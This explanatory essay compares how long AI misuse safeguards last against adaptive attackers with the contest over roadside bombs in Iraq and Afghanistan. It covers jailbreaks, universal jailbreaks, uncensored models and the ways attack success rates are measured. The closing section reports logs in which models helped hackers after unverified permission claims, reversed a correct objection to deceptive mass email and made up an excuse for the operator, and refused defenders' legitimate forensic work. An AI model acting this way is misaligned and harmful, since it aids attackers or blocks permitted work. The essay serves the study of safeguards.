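# How long AI safeguards last against adaptive adversaries: lessons from the contest over roadside bombs

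## What a measure-countermeasure cycle is

A measure-countermeasure cycle is a repeated sequence in which one side introduces a defence, its adversaries find a way round it, and the defender changes the defence. Researchers who study war and terrorism have followed many such cycles, including the contest over improvised explosive devices (IEDs), which are bombs made outside regular military manufacture and often placed at a roadside. Developers of AI systems now face a similar cycle, because some users try to defeat their safeguards, which are measures to stop people from misusing a system or to make its output traceable.

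One short cycle involved rollers pushed ahead of military vehicles. Some roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan were triggered by weight, so troops put a roller in front to set them off. The bomb wrecked the roller, which was cheap by comparison, and spared the people behind it. Bombers then rearranged their devices so that the blast came under the vehicle. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) dates this exchange to 2006 and 2007, relying on a report by the Pentagon's counter-IED office. The Army kept adapting its rollers for years (Van Pool, *Mine rollers designed to blow up, save lives*, 2011). One later version let the driver change the distance between roller and vehicle from inside the cab. "It keeps the enemy guessing," a contractor's site manager told Garibay (*US military fields new mine roller technology to defeat IEDs*, 2011). His claim was still untested, because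 the unit in that article had not yet come under attack with the new roller.

The stages of the cycle all appear in this example or in events close to it. Fielding exposes the defence to real adversaries. Discovery comes when some of them learn that it exists and where it fails, which is rarely difficult with equipment that is driven on public roads. Then somebody finds a way round it, which need not involve a cleverer device. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found in four case studies that terrorist groups also changed how they operated, avoided the defence altogether, or destroyed it.

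Spread should count as a separate stage, because a workaround that only one person knows does limited harm. Trebbi and colleagues note that insurgents in southern Thailand modelled bombs on designs from Iraq. In AI, attackers usually spread jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) points out that people with no harmful purpose may also find and share jailbreaks that others then use. In the last stage, the defender responds and fields a new measure.

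A defence's window of effectiveness is the time between its fielding and the point at which adversaries can routinely get round it. One successful bomb, or one screenshot of a jailbreak, does not close the window. Trebbi and colleagues model the attacker's chance of success in any period as A/(A + D), where A is the attacker's capability and D the defender's. Each capability grows with its owner's spending and with what the owner learns from the other side's previous moves. Suppose the two start equal, so that the chance is one half. A new defence that doubles D cuts the chance to one third, and the attackers bring it back to one half by doubling A. The defence was still useful, even though the chance is the same at the start and the end, because without it the attackers' doubled capability would have raised the chance to two thirds.

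### Adaptive adversaries and Kerckhoffs's principle

An adaptive adversary is an attacker who studies a particular defence and changes methods to defeat it. Much of the disagreement over how well AI safeguards work is about whether the people testing them acted as adaptive adversaries.

An easy way to test a safeguard is to run a fixed collection of known attacks against it and count how many get through. Anyone can repeat such a test, and it catches gross failures. But the attacks predate the safeguard, so none were designed to beat it. A roller tested only against the bombs of 2006 would have kept passing long after bombers had learned to defeat it. In an adaptive test, the attackers know how the safeguard works, watch what it blocks and revise their attacks. They are usually a red team, meaning people or programs that attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses.

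The two kinds of test can give nearly opposite results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with adaptive attacks. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that field such defences.

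The finding by Nasr and colleagues does not translate directly into a length of time. They deliberately assumed attackers with ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence worked at all, not how much effort it took to beat. By their standard, a defence that a cluster of processors can beat in 24 hours is not secure in the cryptographer's sense. That standard is sensible for judging claims of robustness but too coarse for judging durability, because a defence that takes attackers a day to beat is plainly more useful than one that takes them a minute.

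The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for this standard in a French military journal in 1883, writing that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs's principle is practical because designs leak, adversaries capture equipment or watch it at work, and replacing a key is quicker than replacing a whole system. The opposite policy, security through obscurity, depends on attackers not learning the design. It can delay them, but the defender has no good way of knowing for how long.

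Kerckhoffs's principle applies to some AI safeguards better than others. Some watermarks have a key, but filters and a model's trained tendency to refuse do not. The developer can keep the parameters of these safeguards private, but attackers still learn a good deal by sending requests and studying the responses. For these safeguards, the principle is mainly useful as a rule for testing, which is to assume that attackers will learn the design and to share it with the red team from the start. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the red team has at least as much information about the system and its safeguards as a malicious user would.

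### What each AI safeguard does and where it sits

The easiest way to understand the kinds of safeguard is to follow a request through a hosted model, meaning one that runs on its developer's computers and that customers use over the internet.

Account checks come before the request. The operator may verify customers' identities, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and suspend or ban offenders. In the hypothetical service that Clymer and colleagues describe, identity checks make it hard for a banned user to return under another name, and staff report the worst cases to the police. These measures give attackers more to lose from each failed attempt, but they don't make the model harder to fool.

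The request then goes to a misuse classifier, which checks requests, answers or the main model's internal activity and blocks harmful requests and answers. The classifier is either a separate model or a probe, a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity as it runs. An input classifier checks only the request. An output classifier checks the answer, often together with the request, so it can catch an exchange that began innocently. The developer can retrain or replace a classifier without changing the main model, because the two are separate.

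In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until it does so by itself. The resulting tendency is spread through the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate part to inspect or swap. The model usually still has the knowledge needed to answer those requests, and a jailbreak is a way of reaching it.

A watermark is a statistical or visual signal, hidden in an AI system's output, that a detector can recognise later. In text, for instance, the generator can slightly favour certain words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A watermark doesn't prevent anyone from generating content. People defeat it by removing the signal from a finished text or image, or by forging it on something the system never made, and they can do either long afterwards on their own computers.

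The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, groups measures against misuse by function. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep out people who would misuse it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Refusal training and classifiers are system safeguards, account checks are access safeguards, and a programme that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks would be a maintenance safeguard. Watermarks fall outside the scheme because they deal with what happens to output after it leaves the system.

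Developers generally combine several of these. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring under the heading of defence in depth. If two filters each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. Misses are often related, however, because a disguise that fools one filter may well fool another. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a system's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The AI Security Institute has reported finding a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

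### Hosted and open-weight models

The last stage of the cycle, the defender's response, depends on who controls the running copy of the model. The developer controls a hosted model and can replace its classifier for every user at once. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer who trains on newly found jailbreaks and updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. If that fails, the developer can restrict access.

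An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot control or update the downloaded copies. Account checks and external classifiers are part of a hosted service, not the downloaded file, so whoever runs the file can leave them out. Refusal training is built into the parameters, but the user can change those parameters. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can improve the next model but not the copies already downloaded, so the window of effectiveness for that release closes permanently.

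Open-weight models also put a rough limit on what hosted safeguards can achieve. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. A misuser whose request a hosted model refuses may therefore only need to wait a few months for a comparable open-weight model. The gap may differ in other fields.

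### The units of durability

Testers use at least five units to report how long a safeguard lasts. Only calendar days measure the window of effectiveness directly. Estimating days from any of the other units requires assumptions.

| Unit | What it counts | What a conversion into calendar days has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | Time from fielding to routine defeat | Nothing, though the figure depends on how many people tried and how hard |
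| Expert hours | Working time skilled testers needed | Number of attackers, their skill, and whether the work divides among them |
| Queries | Requests sent before one succeeded | Requests per day per account, and how soon bans follow |
| Dollars | Spending on labour, computing or access | The attackers' budget, and the prices they pay |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts in a test that got past the defence | Number of attempts, and whether each has the same independent chance |

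The British government measures AI safeguards by the hours experts need to break them. Its announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's red team needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold rise. The time also varies within a generation. Xander Davies, of the same institute, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours for others', and that some kinds of request were much easier to jailbreak than others.

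Work that takes experts seven hours in the laboratory would take a practised team one working day outside it. A hobbyist of equal skill with an hour to spare each week would need seven weeks. A novice might never succeed, because the seven hours measure the work of people who know what to look for. But if one of the experts published the method, the same novice might need only a few minutes.

Clymer and colleagues convert the time needed to evade safeguards into an estimate of risk. They start with the time a would-be misuser needs when the model has no safeguards, and add the time spent evading them. If a project would take 20 days with an unguarded model and the safeguards add 10, the misuser has the same chance of success after 30 days as he would otherwise have had after 20. The risk then depends on how many people would persist for 30 days, which no red team can measure and experts have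 to estimate. The calculation also needs a definition of the misuser (here a novice with little or no relevant experience and under $30,000) and a fixed number of attempts a year, and it assumes that novices would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk and that an uncertain model is generally better than none.

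The price of breaking a safeguard allows comparison within one test, but it doesn't measure how long the safeguard will last. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. For the two that held, the test gives only a minimum cost, and a better-funded or luckier attacker might still break them. The $300 figure can't be converted into days, because someone who already knows the method can spend that much in an afternoon.

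Attack success rates are the most common unit and the easiest to misread. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that published rates often count a goal as a success if any one of many attempts at it worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that is about 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a real study, which reported a rate of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one, but in effect allowed the first method 392 responses per goal and the second only one. Account bans reduce the attacker's chance by limiting K. With p still at 1%, an operator who shuts an account after ten attempts keeps the chance just under 10%, provided that the attacker cannot open another.

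Even when systems face equal numbers of attempts, someone or something has to judge which answers are harmful, and the judge is usually another program. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Its errors are more often false alarms on the first system and more often missed harmful answers on the second. The measured rates are therefore 60% and 46%, which makes the second system look safer although it is not.

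## Roadside bombs and the defences against them

American and allied troops in Iraq and Afghanistan logged tens of thousands of roadside bombs, noting which exploded, which they found in time and whom the bombs hurt. Researchers can use these records to assess how well the defences worked in the field against people trying to defeat them. But the results, like attack success rates, depend heavily on what one counts.

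Bomb attacks began within days of the invasion of Iraq. On 29 March 2003 a bomb killed four American soldiers at a checkpoint near Najaf. *Defeating the IED* (Carr, 2011), a student paper by a Marine Corps major who had worked on the problem in Iraq, reports 22 incidents in June 2003, more than 600 in June 2004 and more than 2,000 in June 2006. *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (Atkinson, 2007), part of a Washington Post series based on more than 140 interviews, puts the total at more than 81,000 by September 2007. By then, bombs had caused nearly two thirds of American combat deaths in Iraq.

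### Jammers, armour and metal detectors

The same pattern had appeared in Northern Ireland before either war. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule, used homemade bombs from the early 1970s. When it began to set bombs off by radio, the British Army jammed the signals, and the IRA moved to other frequencies and to triggers that did not use radio. Not every method had to be replaced. Trebbi and colleagues mention a cheap gadget for motorists that IRA bombers adapted and then used for decades. They also say the IRA shared its knowledge with armed groups in Colombia, Palestine and Spain. The campaign ended with ceasefires and a political settlement in 1998, while engineers on both sides were still working on new bombs and defences.

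American forces entered Afghanistan in 2001 with only a few short-range jammers, which are transmitters that stop a radio signal from reaching a bomb. The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm* describes what happened next. The Navy had a better jammer by late 2002, and bombers soon learned to switch frequencies. The Army then adapted a device it had used against artillery shells, and bombers found a way around it too. Microwave Journal's *Road Hazards* dates the Army's first large orders for this jammer to the end of 2003. The bombers' countermeasures are harder to date than the jammers, probably because armies keep better records of what they buy than of when it stops being effective.

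Atkinson (2007), in *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop*, reports that radio signals set off as many as 70% of the bombs in some parts of Iraq in early spring 2006. American specialists kept a running list of the frequencies in use and reprogrammed the jammers to match, but each update took weeks, and by then the bombers were using new frequencies. Matters improved after April 2006, when Navy officers with experience of electronic warfare began to join the ground units. By that summer, radio-triggered bombs were less than half of the total, and 18 months after the spring they were 10%. The true fall was smaller than these figures suggest, because the 70% is for the worst areas and the 10% is for the whole country.

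The bombers had gone back to wires, which now set off 40% of the bombs, and to triggers that the victim sets off, which accounted for more than a quarter. American commanders had wanted the return to wires, because a wire is easier to find than a radio signal, at least in theory, and the bomber has to wait near the other end of it. The jammers had worked as intended, but attacks in the first seven months of 2007 still came at a rate of one every 15 minutes. *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War* (Shachtman, 2011) credits the jammers with eventually taking the remote-controlled bomb away from Iraq's insurgents. Shachtman was writing at the invitation of the company that made most of the jammers, but the shares of each trigger type in the Post series support him.

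Armour failed more directly, because bombers could overpower it. The United States had hardly any mine-resistant vehicles in 2003 and spent the next two years adding protection to its existing vehicles. On 3 August 2005 a bomb buried under a road near Haditha destroyed a 26-ton armoured carrier and killed 14 Marines. Atkinson (2007) recounts in *You can't armor your way out of this problem* that such attacks in the Marines' sector of western Iraq rose over the following year from a few a month to an average of four a day. By early summer 2007 buried bombs made up only about 15% of all roadside bombs but were killing more American troops than the rest combined, which made them, on average, at least five times as deadly as the others.

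It is hard to say when armour's window of effectiveness closed. The Haditha bomb proved that attackers had a way around the armour. They were using that method daily by mid-2006, and it was causing most of the deaths by mid-2007. Mid-2006 is the best of these dates, because the method had become routine by then, about a year after the Haditha bomb. Even then the armour was worth having, because most bombs were still of kinds it could resist.

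Much the same thing happened in Afghanistan. Canadian troops had an armoured vehicle that at first stood up well to the Taliban's bombs, and the Taliban responded with bigger charges. When coalition troops received metal detectors in large numbers, the Taliban built bombs with little or no metal in them. In 2010 the Americans sent radar to detect those bombs. Many Afghan bombs were also crude devices that went off when someone stepped on or drove over them, so a jammer had no signal to block.

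### JIEDDO and its three lines of effort

The American response began in October 2003, when the Army set up a task force of about a dozen people under Brigadier General Joseph Votel. According to Carr, Votel thought they could bring the threat under control within six months. In 2004 General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, asked instead for something like the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb. A joint task force for all the services followed in 2005. The Pentagon replaced it with the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) on 18 January 2006, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

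JIEDDO divided its work into three lines of effort. "Defeat the device" dealt with bombs already in place, and paid for jammers, armour, rollers and detectors. "Attack the network" meant finding the people who financed, built and planted bombs, by combining intelligence with police methods such as taking fingerprints from bomb parts. "Train the force" prepared troops before they left home. The case for this training was good because roughly half of all casualties came in a soldier's first three months in Iraq.

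Most of the money in 2007 and 2008 was spent on defeating the device. That was the quickest way to save lives, but it did little harm to the bombers. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008) points out that a jammer leaves the bomb in the ground and the bomber free, so the bomb may still explode later and the bomber may attack again. Early in the war, experts had recommended going after the bombers' networks, and officers had discussed doing so since 2003. But the first attempts were erratic, and the approach became the guiding policy only around 2006 or 2007.

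JIEDDO had particular trouble showing whether any of this worked. Its mission was to defeat bombs "as weapons of strategic influence", a phrase that nobody had defined precisely. It often quoted the number of bombs insurgents needed for each American casualty. Metz (2008), a lieutenant general and then JIEDDO's director, told Congress that the figure had risen above nine. The committee was unimpressed, because this ratio can improve while casualties rise. Suppose insurgents go from 1,000 bombs a month to 3,000, and the number needed for one casualty doubles from five to ten. The defence is now twice as good by JIEDDO's measure, but monthly casualties have risen from 200 to 300. Votel had made a similar argument to Metz's in 2005, when he said that casualties were not rising as fast as the number of bombs.

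Some successes also went unnoticed, because when a jammer worked, the troops driving past often did not know there had been a bomb. By contrast, JIEDDO's intelligence centre counted visits to its website as a sign of usefulness, until the committee's staff learned that most of the visitors were JIEDDO's own employees. The agency later added better measures, such as the share of bombs that troops found before they exploded and the number of vehicles destroyed, but it could still seldom link a change in any of them to a particular piece of equipment.

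Carr thought the assignment itself was hopeless, and compared it to ordering an office to make insurgents give up their Kalashnikov rifles. The Pentagon eventually lowered its ambitions too. *New DoD Agency Focuses on Improvised Threats* (Cronk, 2015) reported that the Pentagon turned JIEDDO into an agency responsible for improvised threats in general in 2015. The new agency did not promise to defeat any threat, and its mission was to help the military prepare for surprises and adapt to them.

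### The Afghan records, 2006–2014

*Insurgent Learning* is the most thorough attempt to measure the whole contest. Trebbi and colleagues obtained declassified American military records of 94,679 events involving bombs in Afghanistan between January 2006 and November 2014. A bomb exploded in 36,681 of these events (about 39%). Troops found and cleared a planted bomb in another 43,420, and discovered a store of bombs or parts in the remaining 14,578. For each explosion, the records give the location to within several metres, the hour, the kind of target and the worst result, from no effect to a death.

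The first question was whether bombs became less likely to explode. The team gave each bomb a score of 1 if it exploded and 0 if troops cleared it, and fitted the equation

Pr(exploded) = β × Time + (effect of the map square) + (effect of the calendar month)

where Time is the number of years since the start of 2006. The two added effects keep shifts in the fighting from passing for changes in skill. Bombs were concentrated in the south, for example, and the most capable bombers tended to spend the winter in Pakistan. What remains is β, the yearly change in the chance that a bomb explodes. If the defences had been getting ahead of the bombers, β should have been negative.

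It was not. The estimates lie between 0.002 and 0.004, a rise of less than half a percentage point a year, and none is statistically different from zero. A second form of the model, which uses odds, gives a small but statistically significant rise, equivalent to moving from 37% in 2006 to 40% in 2014. At the usual 95% level, the least precise estimate is compatible with a fall of up to about eight percentage points over eight years, and the most precise with a fall of up to about two. The results therefore leave room for a modest improvement in finding bombs, but not a large one.

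The team then looked at whether the bombs that exploded hurt anyone, estimating a separate trend for each kind of target. For coalition troops, the main estimate is again a slight rise that could be due to chance. On that estimate, if 30% of explosions had caused a casualty in 2006, about 32.5% would have done so in 2014. In a simpler version of the model, the rise is borderline significant. The chance of a casualty clearly rose for the Afghan police and for Afghan soldiers without coalition support.

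Trebbi and colleagues published the study in 2020 in the *Journal of Political Institutions and Political Economy*, with the same conclusion. The online *Appendix for Insurgent Learning* repeats the analysis with 28,162 district-weeks, each pooling the bombs in one district in one week. In one version of that analysis, the casualty rate rose over the period by roughly 26 percentage points for Afghan forces and by less than one percentage point for coalition forces.

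The appendix considers four ways in which bad records might explain the result. Afghan forces may have reported fewer attacks in later years, but the study uses only what happened to each recorded bomb, never the total. Afghan or coalition units may have concealed casualties, in which case the true trend was probably worse than the measured one. The quality of the records may have slipped as foreign troops withdrew from 2012, but the results hold without those years. These answers are persuasive, but they do not account for bombs that a jammer stopped from exploding without anyone noticing, which would have entered the records only if troops found them or they exploded later. The study also cannot detect the effect of raids that stopped people from making bombs, because it covers only bombs that were planted.

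The larger difficulty is showing that insurgent learning caused the flat line. The team spent more than two years trying and failing to get data on the countermeasures declassified, so they could not compare the bombs before and after a given device arrived. They acknowledge that "we instead infer this indirectly". They argue by elimination. Vehicles, armour and detectors all improved greatly between 2006 and 2014. If bombs remained as effective, then either the new equipment was useless from the start, which they consider highly unlikely, or the insurgents had found ways round it. The cases of the rollers, the Canadian vehicle and the metal detectors suggest that the equipment was useful at first.

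The flat casualty rate for coalition troops has at least one other possible explanation. From about 2010 the American strategy required more patrols on foot, and better vehicles don't protect soldiers who are walking. Safer vehicles and more foot patrols could together have kept the rate flat even if the bombs had not changed. The regressions separate coalition troops from Afghan ones, but they don't separate troops on foot from those in vehicles. This would not explain why troops failed to find a larger share of the bombs, so it is at most a partial explanation, but it weakens the inference.

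The published model does not settle the matter either. In the version with two periods that the appendix solves, insurgents' success stays constant only if

ρ / γ = (Y_G / Y_A)²

where Y_G and Y_A are the budgets of the government and the insurgents, ρ measures how much the government learns from the insurgents' earlier spending, and γ how much the insurgents learn from the government's. If the government had ten times the insurgents' budget, it would have to learn a hundred times as readily as they did. With any other ratio, success rises or falls. So the model allows a flat line, but a flat line is a special case of it and not what one should expect whenever insurgents learn.

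A trend over nine years also doesn't show how long any single defence lasted. The long-run line would be flat if every new detector worked for six months and then stopped working, or if none had ever worked. Muthukrishnan (2019), in *Insurgent Learning Capstone*, found the first pattern, with each new method of clearing bombs raising the clearance rate for a while and then losing its effect. One would expect this sawtooth from a cycle of measures and countermeasures. But the finding comes from a student project and would need to be confirmed with the classified data before anyone relied on it heavily.

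Trebbi and colleagues roughly estimate what would have happened without any new defences by using the Afghan police, whose equipment hardly changed, as a stand-in for coalition troops. If the danger to the troops had grown as quickly as the danger to the police, there would have been 849 more attacks that caused casualties, equal to about one in eighteen of the explosions that hit coalition forces. The police are an imperfect comparison because they were taking over more dangerous work as foreign troops left, which may account for some of the rise in their casualties.

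### Shell's figures

The numbers in Shell's *How the IED Won* (2017) look much better for the defenders. Shell was a US Navy bomb-disposal officer who had served in both wars, and his title suggests he was not trying to flatter the people in charge.

| Source | Place and period | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Iraq and Afghanistan, from the first months of each war to the end of 2011 | Share of bombs found and cleared | Rose from 40% to 60% |
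| Shell | Iraq, over the course of the war | Attacks needed to cause one casualty | Rose from 5 to 20 |
| Shell | Afghanistan, up to 2010 | Attacks needed to cause one casualty | Fell from 14 to 11 |
| Trebbi and colleagues | Afghanistan, 2006 to 2014 | Share of recorded bombs that exploded | No significant fall from an average of about 39% |
| Trebbi and colleagues | Afghanistan, 2006 to 2014 | Share of explosions that caused coalition casualties | No fall |

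Much of the disagreement disappears when Iraq and Afghanistan are considered separately. The improvement from five attacks per casualty to 20 took place in Iraq, for which *Insurgent Learning* has no data. On Afghanistan, Shell is if anything more pessimistic than *Insurgent Learning*. By his figures, a bomb attack there was about a quarter more likely to produce a casualty in 2010 than at the beginning.

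Shell's remaining claim is that the clearance rate rose in both countries. The starting date may matter here, because the Afghan records begin in 2006, more than four years into that war, while Shell starts from its first months. Between 2006 and 2014 troops cleared 54% of the bombs that insurgents planted, or 61% including the stores they discovered, so his final figure of 60% is quite plausible. If most of the improvement came before 2006, when bombs in Afghanistan were still fairly rare, both accounts can be right. If it came between 2006 and 2011, the regressions should have shown it. He does not give the rate year by year, so the question remains open.

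The two results can also differ because they use different measures. Shell compares attacks with casualties, whereas the regressions measure only whether an explosion hurt at least one person. If a bomb that used to injure four soldiers in a vehicle injures only one in a stronger vehicle, the number of attacks per casualty rises fourfold, but the share of explosions that cause a casualty stays the same. Better armour could easily have this effect, and the regressions would miss most of it.

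Better searching would also raise his ratio of bombs to casualties, if his "attacks" include the bombs that troops found in time. As the clearance rate rose from 40% to 60%, the number of bombs that exploded fell from 60 to 40 in every 100. That alone would raise the number of bombs per casualty by half, from five to seven and a half. The rest of the rise to 20 would have to come from explosions that did less harm, whether because of armour, because jamming had pushed bombers towards less effective methods, or because the bombers were less skilled.

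Finally, the targets changed. From 2010 onwards, insurgents in Afghanistan hit fewer coalition units and more Afghan ones, which mostly travelled in ordinary pickup trucks. Around three quarters of the explosions that struck unsupported Afghan soldiers caused a casualty, compared with about half for those with coalition advisers and their equipment. For coalition troops alone, the chance that an explosion caused a casualty rose by less than one percentage point a year. Pooling all the targets raises that figure to nearly five points, which makes the bombs appear to have become far deadlier. Counting only coalition casualties makes the defences look successful, because the share caused by bombs fell from 60% to 40% in 2012, when Afghan forces took the lead. But attacks on Afghan forces rose by 124% that year. Shell concludes that the risk to coalition troops fell because Afghans were now bearing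 it.

### Why attacks fell in Iraq

In Iraq the number of bomb attacks itself fell, and people still disagree about why. It peaked in the first half of 2007, when troops recorded more than 3,000 bombs in each of March, May and June. In July there were about 2,700 attacks, or nearly 90 a day. American deaths from bombs dropped from 88 in May to 27 in September. The Wilson Quarterly overstates the decline for the country as a whole when it writes that bombs had become "relics" across much of Iraq by that summer. Bomb attacks continued to fall, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that bombs still accounted for almost 40% of attacks on coalition forces in Iraq during 2008.

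Better equipment fits the timing of the decline in attacks less well than the other explanations do. Jammers had already had most of their effect by early 2007, when attacks peaked. The new mine-resistant vehicles came too late to have started the decline, since factories were due to reach full production only at the end of that year. It is also unclear why better armour would make insurgents plant fewer bombs, when they could have planted more to compensate, as they seem to have done between 2004 and 2006. Equipment is a much better explanation for the other trend in Iraq, the rising number of attacks it took to hurt someone.

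The raids on bomb networks are a more plausible cause of the decline. They increased quickly just before it, and in the 18 months around it JIEDDO's intelligence helped American forces kill or capture 691 people whom the military classed as high-value terrorists. Raids also remove people who know how to build bombs, which jammers cannot do. But their effect is hard to isolate, because much of the information they depended on came from Iraqis who had begun to turn against the insurgents.

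Two other changes came at almost the same time. In January 2007 President Bush announced the "surge", which raised American troop numbers in Iraq by about 15% and moved many soldiers into the neighbourhoods they were supposed to protect. Meanwhile, Sunni tribes that had fought the Americans or tolerated the insurgents began working with American forces. This movement, known as the Awakening, began in Anbar province in 2006 and spread during 2007. Shell notes that attacks began to fall steeply in June 2007, six months into the surge and as Sunni cooperation grew. The House Armed Services Committee also cites better Iraqi security forces and a ceasefire by the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, whose militia had been among the Americans' main opponents.

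The committee reports that all forms of violence in Iraq decreased, which suggests a political explanation for the decline in bombings rather than a technical one. If the defences had defeated the bomb, insurgents should have switched to rifles, mortars and other weapons, and those attacks should have held up while bombings declined. A fall in all violence is what one would expect if there were fewer insurgents, or if they had less support. Carr argues on similar grounds that bombings declined in Iraq because the insurgency lost, and Shell that the military did no better against the bombs than against the insurgency as a whole. Both are probably right about the number of attacks. It is much less clear how much credit belongs to the surge and how much to the Awakening. They overlapped in time and supported each other, since the tribes knew who the bombers were and the additional troops could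 protect people who informed on them.

Bombings in Afghanistan rose as those in Iraq fell, even though the same agency supplied troops in both wars with many of the same devices. Incidents in Afghanistan passed 800 a month in July 2009, according to GAO. A year later, bombs there injured 378 American troops in a single month, about 15 times as many as two years before. This suggests that the equipment alone did not end the bombing in Iraq. The comparison is rough, because the equipment suited Afghanistan less well. Many bombs there had no radio to jam, and the heavy vehicles that had protected troops on Iraqi roads could not cope with much of the terrain.

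## How adversaries adapt and what sets their speed

*Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, compares how the IRA, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia and several Palestinian groups responded to new government defences. These groups changed their practices, changed or replaced their technology, avoided the defences, or attacked them. The ways bombers in Iraq and Afghanistan got round jammers, armour and metal detectors fit the same four categories.

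### Four ways round a defence

Adversaries often found it easiest to change how they operated. IRA members wore baseball caps to hide their faces from street cameras, and the groups in all of RAND's cases chose people who did not match the profiles guards looked for. People who misuse AI can similarly change what they tell the model. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published a study of chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had left behind. Most of the hackers got what they wanted by claiming to have permission.

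The IRA changed its technology to defeat British jamming by developing new triggers. Some people who misuse AI also build new tools to get around safeguards. Talos describes an automated hacking toolkit, Hephaestus, whose makers designed it to send the model innocent-looking requests. The toolkit ran for several months, mostly against targets in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model ever refused a request.

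Adversaries can avoid a defence by attacking where it doesn't apply. After the authorities surrounded London's financial district with cameras and checkpoints, the IRA staged its later attacks outside them. An AI misuser can turn to an uncensored model, usually an open-weight model whose refusal training somebody has removed. One Spanish-speaking hacker in the Talos logs spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. The first model's safeguard held, but it did not prevent the misuse. Defenders can't always switch models so quickly. When intruders broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main hosted model refused to analyse the evidence. Cisco Talos says this delayed the response.

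The IRA also attacked defences directly. It bombed the police forensic laboratory in 1992, and made so many hoax calls to a confidential tip line that, according to one IRA leader, soldiers came to distrust the tips. When Belfast had three bomb-disposal teams, the IRA could overwhelm them by combining several bombs with many hoaxes.

These attacks have no close, well-documented counterpart against AI safeguards. The security company ReliaQuest describes malware from June 2025 that contained text meant to mislead AI security tools. The trick did not work on updated models, and it targeted a malware scanner rather than a safeguard against misuse. Removing refusal training from a downloaded model destroys a safeguard, but only in that copy and any copies made from it. Customers of a hosted service can't tamper with its classifiers.

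These strategies overlap. Switching to an uncensored model, for example, is both a change of technology and a way of avoiding the defence. RAND's cases probably make attackers look more successful than they were. The researchers relied largely on public information and interviews, and they acknowledge that the groups probably never beat some defences, which governments had good reason to keep secret.

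### What misusers' own logs show

Most evidence about attacks on AI safeguards comes from red teams, so the chat logs Talos examined are valuable as a record of real misusers. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found that the hackers usually claimed to own the target or have permission to attack it, and the model complied without proof. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

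One operator, who understood little programming, wanted software for flooding websites with traffic and said they were testing their own home network. The model built the software. It repeatedly objected once it became clear that the operator was controlling other people's devices, including nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but by then the operator already had a working tool.

Another operator was sending bulk email to tens of millions of old addresses, disguised as routine account notices. The model first explained accurately why this was deceptive, but reversed its judgement when the operator replied that the recipients were former users of the site. File names contradicted that claim, and the model invented an innocent explanation for them.

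Some refusals held. A model declined to write a fake personnel form for stealing passwords, and in another case a model asked for written authorisation before it would run an attack program against a live website. But elsewhere in the same operator's logs, a short claim to own the site was enough for a model to proceed.

For many of these tasks the window of effectiveness was close to zero, because the safeguard failed at the first plausible excuse. This is partly due to the nature of computer security, where professional testers make the same requests as criminals and a model cannot verify who owns a server. Safeguards against biological weapons, for example, may not be as weak, since far fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask for that kind of help.

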